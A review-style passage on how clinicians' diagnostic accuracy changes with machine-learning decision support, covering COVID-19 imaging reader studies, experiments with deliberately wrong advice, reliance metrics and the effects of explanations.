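Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021) reviewed 37 pre-pandemic studies of machine-learning diagnostic systems in *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*. Many of these studies also measured the software's accuracy on its own. Of 75 such results, 45 improved when a clinician made the final decision and 25 got worse. Few studies tested whether these differences could be due to chance, but clinicians clearly did not just pass on the software's answers.

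### How researchers run reader studies

Some researchers show clinicians the tool's advice next to the image during the first reading, as in a hospital where the software finishes its analysis before the doctor opens the scan. They also need readings made without the tool for comparison. The two groups may differ in skill if other clinicians do these readings, and the same clinicians may remember the cases if they do them in another session.

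Other researchers show the tool's advice only after the clinician has given an answer, and then let the clinician change it. This is quick, and it compares each clinician's answers with and without help on the same image. But the clinician always gets a second look at the image before the final answer, which might improve accuracy even without the advice. Clinicians may also be reluctant to change an answer they have just recorded, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

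A washout interval, a break of days or weeks between sessions, gives readers time to forget the cases. If everyone reads without help first, though, practice still favours the aided session. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, a study of general chest X-rays. Twelve physicians each read 230 images, with the program's help on about half, and swapped the halves four weeks later. Their average AUC rose slightly, from 0.861 without help to 0.886 with it, but stayed just below the program's 0.901.

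The timing of the advice can reverse its effect on accuracy. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021), a review of 38 chest imaging studies, describes a 2007 experiment by Beyer and colleagues in which four radiologists searched 50 CT scans for nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. Their sensitivity was 56.5% without the software. It rose to 61.6% when they saw the software's marks from the start, and fell to 52.9% when they saw the marks after giving a first answer. They took 43 seconds longer per scan with the first design and 20 seconds less with the second. Another team found no significant difference between the two designs, and Vasey and colleagues found gains more often when the advice came second. Because the bias has no consistent direction, readers of these studies cannot correct for it.

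### The COVID-19 studies

Two of the main COVID-19 reader studies, *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and *Using artificial intelligence to assist radiologists in distinguishing COVID-19* (Yang, Lure and colleagues, 2021), used CT scans. Zhang and colleagues ran a much smaller CT study. Dorr and colleagues used chest X-rays, as did *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

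The table shows the readers' average sensitivity and specificity without and with the tool. RT-PCR was the reference standard for COVID-19 in all five studies. The figures for Yang, Zhang and Dorr come from the review by Li and colleagues, which does not report every measure.

| Study | Readers | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, CT | 6 radiologists | 119 | 79% → 88% | 88% → 91% |
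| Yang and colleagues, CT | 3 radiologists | 60 | 89.5% → 94.2% | Not listed |
| Zhang and colleagues, CT | 2 physicians | 15 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Dorr and colleagues, X-ray | 23 radiologists, 31 emergency physicians | 60 | 47% → 61% | 79% → 75% |
| Hwang and colleagues, X-ray | 5 chest radiologists | 172 | 64.5% → 63.0% | 64.3% → 69.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues, X-ray | 5 physicians from other fields | 172 | 54.3% → 61.8% | 58.9% → 65.2% |

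Sensitivity rose in every group with figures except the chest radiologists. Only Dorr and colleagues recorded a fall in specificity.

### Experienced radiologists with CT scans

Bai and colleagues asked radiologists with 10 to 20 years of experience to decide whether each scan showed COVID-19 or another kind of pneumonia. The radiologists were given only the scan and the patient's age. At least a day later, they read the same scans in a new order, this time with the program's estimate. With the estimate, each radiologist correctly classified about six more of the 119 patients on average.

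The program alone had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96% on these scans, so the radiologists would have done better by accepting all its diagnoses, and must have overruled correct ones several times. Accepting them all would be a poor policy at other hospitals, however, because the program's accuracy fell from 96% to 87% on patients from two hospitals outside the training data. That is close to the 85% that the radiologists had reached on the first set without help.

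Some of the gain may come from practice and memory, because all six radiologists read the scans without help first and then with the tool only a day later. The study had no comparison group that read the scans twice without help, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The origin of the scans is a more serious problem. Most of the infected patients came from China, while most of the others came from the United States and had fallen ill before the pandemic. The infected patients were also 14 years younger on average. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the program or the radiologists might have detected differences between scans from different places. If the program did, its results gave the radiologists the same advantage, and would help them less in a hospital where all the patients come from the same area.

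The three radiologists in the study by Yang and colleagues caught almost nine in ten infections without the program. With its help, they caught more than the 91.8% that *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* reports for the program alone. Developers hope for this result, in which the clinician and the software correct each other's mistakes. However, the radiologists' overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 94.1% to 95.1%, which implies little or no gain in specificity.

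For the study by Zhang and colleagues, the review lists only reading time, which fell from 3.6 to 0.7 minutes in total with the program's help. Faster reading is useful only if it is still correct. If these totals cover all 15 scans, the two physicians spent about three seconds on each scan when using the program, which is hardly enough to check its result.

### Chest X-rays and readers with less training

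The study by Dorr and colleagues had far more readers than the CT studies. With the tool, physicians' sensitivity rose by 14 points and their specificity fell by only 4, so their greater willingness to diagnose COVID-19 does not fully explain the change. Among 1,000 patients, physicians with the same results would catch 42 more infections and raise 28 more false alarms if 30% were infected, but would catch only 4 more infections and raise 39 more false alarms if 3% were infected. Even with the tool, they would miss about four in ten infected patients.

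Hwang and colleagues tested a commercial program trained to detect several lung abnormalities, but not trained on any COVID-19 images. Of their 172 patients, 80 had COVID-19. The other 92 had negative tests and no pneumonia on CT, so the task was easier than telling COVID-19 from other pneumonias. The readers scored each X-ray for signs of pneumonia, then saw the program's result and could change their scores.

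Physicians who were not radiologists improved most with the tool. Their average AUC rose from 0.584 to 0.664, while the chest radiologists' stayed at about 0.70. The radiologists also looked at every image twice and did not improve, which suggests that the second look was not the main reason for the other physicians' gain. Even with the tool, the other physicians were less accurate than the radiologists without it, and less accurate than the tool alone, which had an AUC of 0.714.

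One X-ray shows how the program could help. The patient had fever and breathlessness, probably caused by a blood clot in the lung. Eight of the ten readers saw signs of pneumonia that were not there, but only three still did after learning that the program had found none.

The program was less good at identifying patients without COVID-19. Its specificity was 52%, lower than that of either group of readers, yet both groups' specificity rose with its help, significantly among the non-radiologists. The readers must have followed some of its advice and rejected much of the rest. They could see a probability for each image, so they may have ignored positive results with lower probabilities.

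*Artificial Intelligence–assisted chest X-ray assessment scheme for COVID-19* also reports that radiologists had better sensitivity and precision with AI assistance. Its program did best on X-rays that the radiologists considered normal, correctly sorting 92% of them into infected and uninfected. Maps of the program's attention highlighted the heart's shadow on these images, and the paper suggests that COVID-19 may cause subtle changes there. It is at least as plausible that the program learned to recognize AP views, in which the heart looks larger, instead of the disease. If so, a radiologist who followed the program's advice would appear to improve in the study but might gain nothing at a hospital that uses AP views differently.

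### Why two reviews disagree

The two systematic reviews reach different conclusions about how much software helps clinicians. Li and colleagues found that with its help, average sensitivity rose from 67.8% to 74.6% and average specificity from 82.2% to 85.4%, and they conclude that performance generally improved. Vasey and colleagues found "no robust evidence" that using such systems was associated with better diagnosis.

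Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Li and colleagues averaged results across different diseases and programs, and most of their studies concerned lung nodules. They also note that researchers may be more likely to publish studies of programs that work well. Vasey and colleagues counted 107 results that the original papers had tested for statistical significance. Of these, 54 showed an increase with help, 4 showed a decrease, and 49 showed no change or an unclear one. A result without a significant change is weak evidence that a tool is useless, because the median study had only four clinicians.

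The six most informative studies in the review by Vasey and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice because they took patients consecutively or at random and gave clinicians the usual medical information. Of the 20 results in these studies, 16 showed no significant difference and four showed an improvement. Six studies are too few to prove that the benefit disappears in realistic conditions, but they give a hospital good reason to expect smaller gains than the average Li and colleagues report.

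In the review by Vasey and colleagues, the most consistent improvement was in how often clinicians agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues found the same for COVID-19. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because clinicians who all see the same advice will tend to agree even when it is wrong.

In their review, Vasey and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited more often, as in the COVID-19 study by Hwang and colleagues. Li and colleagues reported more mixed results in their review, with experienced physicians gaining more in some studies. They suggest that experts who do not improve may be confident in their own judgement. They also describe readers as more willing to add a finding they had missed than to withdraw a false alarm, which would explain why sensitivity rises more often than specificity.

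### Emergency physicians and the next decision

In many hospitals, an emergency physician reads the chest X-ray and decides what to do before a radiologist sees it. Kim, Han and colleagues simulated this at a South Korean hospital in *Effect of deep learning-based assistive technology use on chest radiograph interpretation* (2021). The study used patients from September 2019, so none had COVID-19. The software checked for nodules, collapsed lungs and consolidation.

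Seven emergency physicians reviewed 388 cases, each with the X-ray, any earlier X-rays, the patient's main complaint, vital signs and blood results. They read the X-ray and decided whether the patient could go home, needed an outpatient appointment or needed admission. Then they saw the software's result and answered again. A radiologist had determined the correct reading with the help of a CT scan from the same day.

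With the software, the seven physicians' sensitivity rose from 62.0% to 68.9% and their specificity from 88.3% to 91.4%. All seven found more abnormalities, but only those with less than two years of experience had a significant gain in specificity, from 85.5% to 90.3%. The physicians had far more information than the readers in the COVID-19 studies, so the benefit of such software does not depend entirely on the reader lacking the patient's history.

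Reading X-rays more accurately rarely led physicians to change their decisions about patients. They changed 126 of about 2,700 decisions, or fewer than 5%, and the less experienced physicians were less consistent. In 48 of these cases, the physician's impression went from unclear to clear, which Kim and colleagues interpret as inexperienced physicians becoming more confident. But the study had a correct answer only for the X-ray, not for where the patient should go, so it cannot show whether the added confidence was justified.

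### Advice that leads to more tests

Clinicians can also respond to advice by ordering another test. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) studied this with 231 physicians in Turkish emergency departments. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Each physician judged 20 X-rays, half from patients with a pneumothorax, then saw the software's result and said whether they would order a CT scan.

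The share of answers in favour of a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, and most of the increase was in patients who had a pneumothorax. The researchers had expected fewer CT scans, and 80% of the physicians thought that such software could reduce unnecessary ones.

The size of this increase is unreliable because the two questions differed. In the first, physicians judged whether the X-ray showed a pneumothorax and could choose a CT only by answering "not sure". Someone who was sure of the diagnosis but still wanted a CT therefore counted as not ordering one. In the second, everyone answered directly about CT. The two answers also contradicted each other in about 30% of the pairs. Without these pairs, the rise was from 11.5% to 16.7%, and there was no significant change for patients without a pneumothorax.

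The figures for small, hard-to-see cases need a similar correction. Cırıl and colleagues report that physicians "captured" 54.8% of these cases before seeing the software's result and 85.0% afterwards. The first figure counts only answers that a pneumothorax was present, while the second also counts requests for a CT. Counting both kinds of answer each time gives a smaller but still substantial rise, from 71% to 85%. Physicians had initially seen no pneumothorax in 339 answers on these cases, and in 211 of them they now asked for a CT that would have found it.

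With COVID-19, the equivalent would be a second swab or a CT scan for a patient the doctor had been ready to clear. The pneumothorax study provides little evidence about the drawbacks of such caution, because the software was right on every image. A COVID-19 tool that raises many false alarms would also lead to more tests for uninfected patients.

Other recent studies of pneumothorax suggest large gains for beginners. Cırıl and colleagues cite a Munich study in which the AUC of non-radiology trainees rose from 0.846 to 0.974 with the software's help, and a Taiwanese study in which every group improved and the most junior readers improved most. The gains may not be as large for faint signs of pneumonia, because a pneumothorax has a visible edge that a doctor can check once the software has pointed it out.

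### How the experiments differ from hospital work

Disease is much more common in reader studies than in most hospitals. Almost half of the patients in Hwang and colleagues' study had COVID-19, and two thirds of those in Kim and colleagues' study had an abnormal X-ray. Readers who see many positive cases may come to expect them and accept alarms more readily. In a month with few cases, when most alarms are false, the same doctors might start to ignore the tool, and sensitivity would improve less than it did in the studies.

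Most readers in the COVID-19 studies also had little or no clinical information about the patients. A doctor who knows that a patient has lost the sense of smell and lives with an infected person has less to gain from a program's reading of the X-ray. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that doctors with clinical information would still benefit somewhat, but the physicians in that study were looking for visible abnormalities rather than a particular virus.

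Nobody in these experiments had to isolate a patient or was held responsible for a missed infection, and the physicians in the study by Kim and colleagues had no time limit. In a crowded emergency department, a doctor may check the advice less carefully, or may order another swab instead of choosing a diagnosis. A study that allows only "COVID-19" or "other pneumonia" as answers cannot detect whether doctors would order another swab.

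Most studies offered few chances to see how wrong advice affects readers. The program that Bai and colleagues tested misclassified about 5 of the 119 scans. The program that Hwang and colleagues studied was wrong about 67 of 172 patients, judged by RT-PCR. But average accuracy cannot show how often readers gave up a correct answer because of the program. To measure that, researchers have to compare each reader's answers before and after wrong advice, and some have deliberately given wrong advice to do so.

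## What clinicians do when the tool is wrong

Researchers who compare a clinician's answers before and after advice can learn about reliance only from cases where the first answer and the advice differ. A clinician who already agrees with the tool has no reason to change their answer.

### How researchers measure reliance

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes of such a disagreement. A clinician whose first answer was right can keep it after wrong advice or give it up. A clinician whose first answer was wrong can correct it after right advice or stick to it. This gives two rates:

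abandonment rate = correct first answers given up after wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

correction rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the correction rate "relative positive AI reliance". It uses "relative positive self-reliance" for the share of correct answers that people kept, which is one minus the abandonment rate.

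A study needs to report how often doctors follow the tool when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Both rates are 100% for a doctor who always follows the tool and zero for one who always ignores it. If a study reports only how often doctors switched to the tool's answer, readers can't tell whether the doctors were judging the advice or simply following it.

For answers on a scale, such as a probability, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

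weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

The weight given to the advice measures how far a doctor moved towards the tool's estimate, but not whether the doctor was right to move. It is 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it completely. If a doctor first puts the probability of COVID-19 at 20%, sees a tool's estimate of 80% and settles on 35%, the weight is 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25.

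Asking clinicians how much they trust a tool is easier than measuring how they rely on it, but less informative. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of reliance and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice. Twenty of these studies recruited novices, so their results may not apply to doctors.

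### When a tool becomes less accurate

Suppose a clinician would diagnose 800 of 1,000 cases correctly without help. Wrong advice leads the clinician to abandon 30% of correct answers, and right advice leads them to correct 50% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the clinician's errors are independent of the tool's. The table compares a tool that is right in 90% of cases with one whose accuracy has fallen to 65%.

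| Per 1,000 cases | Tool 90% accurate | Tool 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers that meet wrong advice | 80 | 280 |
| Of these, abandoned | 24 | 84 |
| Wrong first answers that meet right advice | 180 | 130 |
| Of these, corrected | 90 | 65 |
| Correct final answers | 866 | 781 |

The clinician's accuracy rises from 80% to 86.6% with the more accurate tool and falls to 78.1% with the less accurate one, although the clinician treats advice the same way in both columns. A tool's accuracy can realistically fall from the higher level to the lower one when a hospital's patients or X-rays differ from those the developers used, and 65% was BlueDocAI's accuracy in South Carolina. A doctor who learned to rely on a tool while it was accurate may not notice the change.

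At these rates, the tool does more harm than good when its accuracy is below about 71%. For a clinician who is right in 900 cases, that threshold rises to 84%, because the clinician has more correct answers to lose and fewer mistakes to correct.

The assumption that the clinician and the tool err independently is probably incorrect. In *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for COVID-19 diagnosis*, a 2020 CT study, five radiologists distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonia in 100 cases. Their readings were wrong 11% of the time when the program was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong. The program was wrong in only seven cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the clinician in the example errs twice as often on the cases the tool gets wrong, the results fall slightly, to 86.3% and 77.4%, mainly because the tool catches fewer of the clinician's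 mistakes.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Several teams have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice, but not about whether a patient has COVID-19, so the evidence comes almost entirely from other diseases. The closest study is *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which tested CORONET, a program that estimates how severe COVID-19 will be in a patient with cancer and recommends admission or discharge. The patients already had a COVID-19 diagnosis, so the program's advice concerned prognosis.

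The following studies involved conditions other than COVID-19. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used chest X-rays, as did *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), in which readers looked for signs of lung cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a program for recognising autism.

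| Experiment | Participants | Task | Correct after wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists | 8 chest X-rays, 2 with wrong advice | About 50% | About 90% after right advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 127 internal and emergency physicians | Same X-rays | About 38% | About 75% after right advice |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | 4 X-rays with cancer, labelled normal | 67–79% | 97% without advice |
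| Bernstein and colleagues | Same radiologists | 8 X-rays without cancer, labelled abnormal | 14–20% | 49% without advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 50 mammograms, 12 with wrong advice | 20–46%, depending on experience | 80–82% after right advice |
| Wysocki and colleagues | 23 healthcare professionals | 10 patients with cancer and COVID-19, 2 with wrong advice | 35% and 52% | About 88% after right advice |
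| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees | Whether to refer a child for an autism evaluation | 40.0% (10 decisions) | 62.5% (32 decisions) after right advice |

Comparing clinicians' accuracy after wrong advice with their accuracy after right advice overstates the harm of wrong advice, because right advice improves accuracy. In the worked example, the clinician is right in 90% of cases after right advice and 56% after wrong advice. The harm from wrong advice accounts for 24 points of that 34-point gap, and the benefit of right advice accounts for the other 10.

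Gaube and colleagues gave each physician a short case history, the X-ray and a written diagnosis. For the two wrong diagnoses, they also wrote plausible supporting findings. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. This label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but followed it about as often as the advice labelled as a radiologist's.

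Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Two cases per person are too few to identify unusually trusting doctors, although the paper calls those who accepted both "susceptible", which suggests a lasting trait. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to the actual result. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

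The study probably overstates how well physicians coped with wrong advice. It counted physicians as correct whenever they rejected a wrong diagnosis, even if their alternative was also wrong. It also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many physicians gave up a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 X-rays first without advice and then in three more sessions with results from a fictitious program, deciding each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists lost a net fifth to a third of their correct answers on X-rays with cancer and 60% to 71% on those without. The figures for X-rays with cancer are imprecise because they come from 20 readings per session. The false alarms were probably harder to resist because an unnecessary scan is a smaller mistake than a missed cancer.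 Doctors may accept false COVID-19 alarms just as easily when the only consequence is another swab.

The radiologists also accepted false alarms slightly more often when they believed the program's result would stay in the patient's record (86%) than when they believed the researchers would delete it (80.5%). They may have been reluctant to leave evidence that they had contradicted the program.

CORONET got two recommendations wrong because it considers only the severity of COVID-19. It recommended discharging one patient who had kidney trouble and a dangerous reaction to chemotherapy, and another who needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. The case descriptions included these facts, but 15 of the 23 participants discharged the first patient and 11 discharged the second, whose recommendation came with an explanation. Wysocki and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. They designed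 all ten cases to be equally difficult, but nobody judged the cases without the tool, so some participants might have discharged these two patients anyway.

The headline figures make the autism study look like much stronger evidence than it is. Clinicians decided correctly in 62.5% of cases after correct advice and 40.0% after incorrect advice, but the second figure is based on only ten decisions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The incorrect advice concerned only two children. Without the program, participants were right about one of them in only three of six decisions, so this case was probably difficult to begin with. The researchers had also accidentally left a statement in that child's notes that the child had autism. Even so, only two of six participants reached that conclusion when the program suggested otherwise.

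Similar mistakes happen in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and 10% of the patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### When later results contradict the tool

Hospital clinicians can often find out later whether a tool's advice was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians in total, on whether physicians learn from such feedback. The experiments concerned the treatment of an invented disease, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

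Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each a drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The researchers told the physicians that an AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

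| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

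The labels influenced which evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fared without the drug. Lack of evidence is a less convincing explanation for the physicians' errors in the second experiment, where the average physician treated 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. These patients were equally likely to recover with or without the drug, but the physicians still rated its effectiveness for this group at 47 out of 100.

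Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an established classification may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. They also had no comparison group that saw labels from another source. In an earlier experiment, they found that members of the public responded similarly to labels not presented as coming from AI. Physicians may therefore give too much weight to any official-looking label.

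A COVID-19 tool could limit feedback in a similar way. If doctors stop ordering swabs for the patients it clears, they will rarely discover which of those patients were infected. To find the missed infections, the hospital would have to keep testing at least some of these patients.

### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians who ignore correct advice can lose the benefit of an accurate tool. If the clinician in the worked example corrected only 10% of their own mistakes when the tool was right, instead of 50%, they would be right in 79.4% of cases with the 90% accurate tool, slightly less often than without it.

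In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays with and without seeing a program's estimates. The program had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participants, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by only 18%, which would be a weight of advice of about 0.18 if everyone had moved by the same proportion.

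To explain the result, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the program's result)

The likelihood ratio works as it did for symptoms. When b = 1, the radiologist gives the program's result its full weight. The participants behaved as if b were below 1, giving the result less than its full weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

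Underweighting alone would make the program less helpful but not harmful. The harm came from participants treating the program's result as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read and often reflected the same shadow. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The program's result is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, but only 1.5 times as likely once the radiologist's own observations are taken into account. The correct final probability is 27%. A radiologist who counts the result as independent evidence arrives at 50%, and one who also gives it half weight arrives at 33%, which is still too high.

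This can explain why the program's estimates improved accuracy when they were close to zero but reduced it when they were in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should have either the radiologist or the program decide most cases alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better. That conclusion depends on the program being better than most radiologists. The COVID-19 programs described earlier were mostly no better than radiologists, and some became much less accurate at new hospitals, so the argument for letting these programs decide alone is far weaker.

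Clinicians are also often right to reject a tool's advice. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the program in 86 instances and were right in 76. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a colleague, although they dismissed a few cancers that the program had correctly flagged. A hospital that only counts how often doctors override a tool cannot tell whether they had good reason to.

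### Differences by experience

Less experienced clinicians are generally more likely to follow wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right in 20% of cases after wrong advice, compared with 46% for very experienced ones. When the program in the autism study was wrong, trainees were wrong in all four of their decisions, while fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which experienced doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more often. Experience doesn't fully protect clinicians, since even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after wrong advice.

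Experienced clinicians may also use correct advice less. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, a study of brain scan reports, junior radiologists changed 30% of their diagnoses with AI support, while senior radiologists changed 21%. Most changes in both groups were correct. In the autism study, fully trained clinicians were right in 9 of 16 decisions after correct advice and trainees were right in 11 of 16, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

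A weak tool can reduce a specialist's accuracy more than a trainee's, because the specialist, though harder to mislead, has more correct answers to lose. Suppose a trainee is right in 70% of cases, abandons half of those correct answers when the tool is wrong, and corrects 60% of mistakes when the tool is right. A specialist is right in 90% of cases, and the corresponding rates are 20% and 30%. With a tool that is 65% accurate, the trainee's accuracy hardly changes, at just over 69%, while the specialist's drops to about 86%. With a tool that is 90% accurate, the trainee reaches 83% and the specialist 91%.

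### What reliance measures leave out

All these measures judge the clinician by whether the tool was right. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this can be misleading, partly because clinicians have experience and information that the tool lacks. A doctor might isolate a patient despite a negative COVID-19 score because the patient's husband is infected. If the patient turns out not to be infected, a reliance study would count the doctor as having rejected correct advice, even though isolation was sensible given what the doctor knew. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this point, because radiologists made more accurate estimates when they were given the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use.

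Sivaraman and colleagues also object that clinicians can follow part of a recommendation. Wrong advice can even help if it leads to a test that finds a different illness. The tool may also play a different role in a hospital than in the experiment. For instance, even accurate advice may be useless if it appears after the doctor has ordered a test. Clinicians may use the tool in ways the researchers never planned to measure, such as citing its explanation to justify a decision to a colleague.

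Sivaraman and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test an alternative. They recommend that researchers first decide which behaviour matters and then recreate the clinician's real work as closely as possible. Radiologists could write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting one. Researchers could also measure whether the tool helps clinicians with later tasks and with communication between staff and patients. Sivaraman and colleagues would still measure trust and reliance where the experiment is realistic enough.

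*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with the best achievable by combining their own first predictions with the tool's. For the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a similar calculation gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the program alone, so even combining the two perfectly would have brought only a modest gain. This benchmark counts clinicians' extra information only if it affected their first prediction.

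Clinicians do not always use the extra information they have. The participants in the CORONET experiment could read about the chemotherapy in the case descriptions, but about half or more still followed the recommendation to discharge. A COVID-19 study would therefore need to record what the doctor knew, whether the patient had another swab, where the patient waited for the result, and whether an infected patient ended up in a shared bay.

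## Whether explanations and confidence scores help clinicians judge advice

Developers have tried to help clinicians notice wrong advice by showing the reasons for each recommendation or an indication of its reliability. This information is useful if clinicians then abandon fewer correct answers or correct more wrong ones. If it only makes them follow all advice more often or less often, it improves one of these rates and worsens the other.

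### What a clinician may see

The table lists the main kinds of display.

| Display | How the software produces it | What the clinician learns |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Estimates how much each part of the image affected the score | Where the network found its evidence |
| Feature contributions | Divides the score among the patient's measurements | Which results raised or lowered the score |
| Counterfactual | Searches for a small change in the data that would alter the result | What would have to be different |
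| Rule | Searches for a few conditions that nearly always give this result | Which results were enough by themselves |
| Similar cases | Retrieves images or records of earlier patients | What comparable patients looked like, or how often the tool was right about them |
| Confidence | Reports the model's score for this patient | How strongly the model favours its answer |
| Overall accuracy | Repeats a figure from a validation study | How often the tool is right on average |

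Developers can produce a heatmap in several ways. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers, so its map shows coarse, blurred patches. Integrated gradients is the image-blending technique that DeGrave and colleagues used to look for shortcuts. LIME hides different parts of the image, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

SHAP, a common method for explaining scores based on blood tests and vital signs, calculates each measurement's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to every combination of the others. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score. CORONET, the program for patients with cancer and COVID-19, shows them as bars and recommends admission when the score is above 1.0. If the average score were 0.9, and low oxygen added 0.5 while a normal blood count subtracted 0.2, the patient's score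 would be 1.2 and the program would recommend admission, mainly because of the low oxygen.

A 90% confidence score for COVID-19 is accurate only if about nine in ten patients with that score are infected. Many neural networks do not meet this condition without further adjustment, and a hospital adopting one has to check it on its own patients.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' marks

Researchers can test a heatmap by comparing it with the areas a radiologist marks as diseased. *CT-xCOV* (2023) did this for a COVID-19 program that reads CT scans, using the Dice score:

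Dice = 2 × area of overlap ÷ (area of the heatmap + area of the radiologist's marks)

On a scale where a perfect match scores 100%, Grad-CAM scored 55%, integrated gradients 29% and LIME 24%, so three methods applied to the same program gave very different pictures of what it had used. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 26 medical experts judged heatmaps for pneumonia X-rays and COVID-19 CT scans. Most also preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, but they wanted more accurate maps and more detail about why an area was important. They were neutral on whether the maps increased their trust.

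Comparing a heatmap with the radiologist's marks tests the network and the heatmap method together, so a low score could come from a fault in either. If a network relies on the edge of the scanner table, for example, an accurate heatmap should highlight the table and score badly. A close match also does not prove that the heatmap shows what the network relied on.

### Higher trust and lower reliance

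In *The effect of machine learning explanations on user trust for automated diagnosis*, Goel, Sindhgatta and colleagues (2022) also compared radiologists' marks on CT scans of COVID-19 patients with the explanations that several algorithms produced for a deep-learning program, then tested how clinicians reacted. The explanations had high precision, meaning that most of the areas they highlighted were ones the radiologists had marked. Their recall was significantly lower because they missed many of the marked areas.

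The researchers then ran a controlled experiment on how clinicians used the program. With explanations, clinicians said they trusted the automated diagnosis more, but they relied on it less. Goel and colleagues attribute the lower reliance to explanations that differed from human judgement, mainly in their low recall. The clinicians wanted explanations that missed less.

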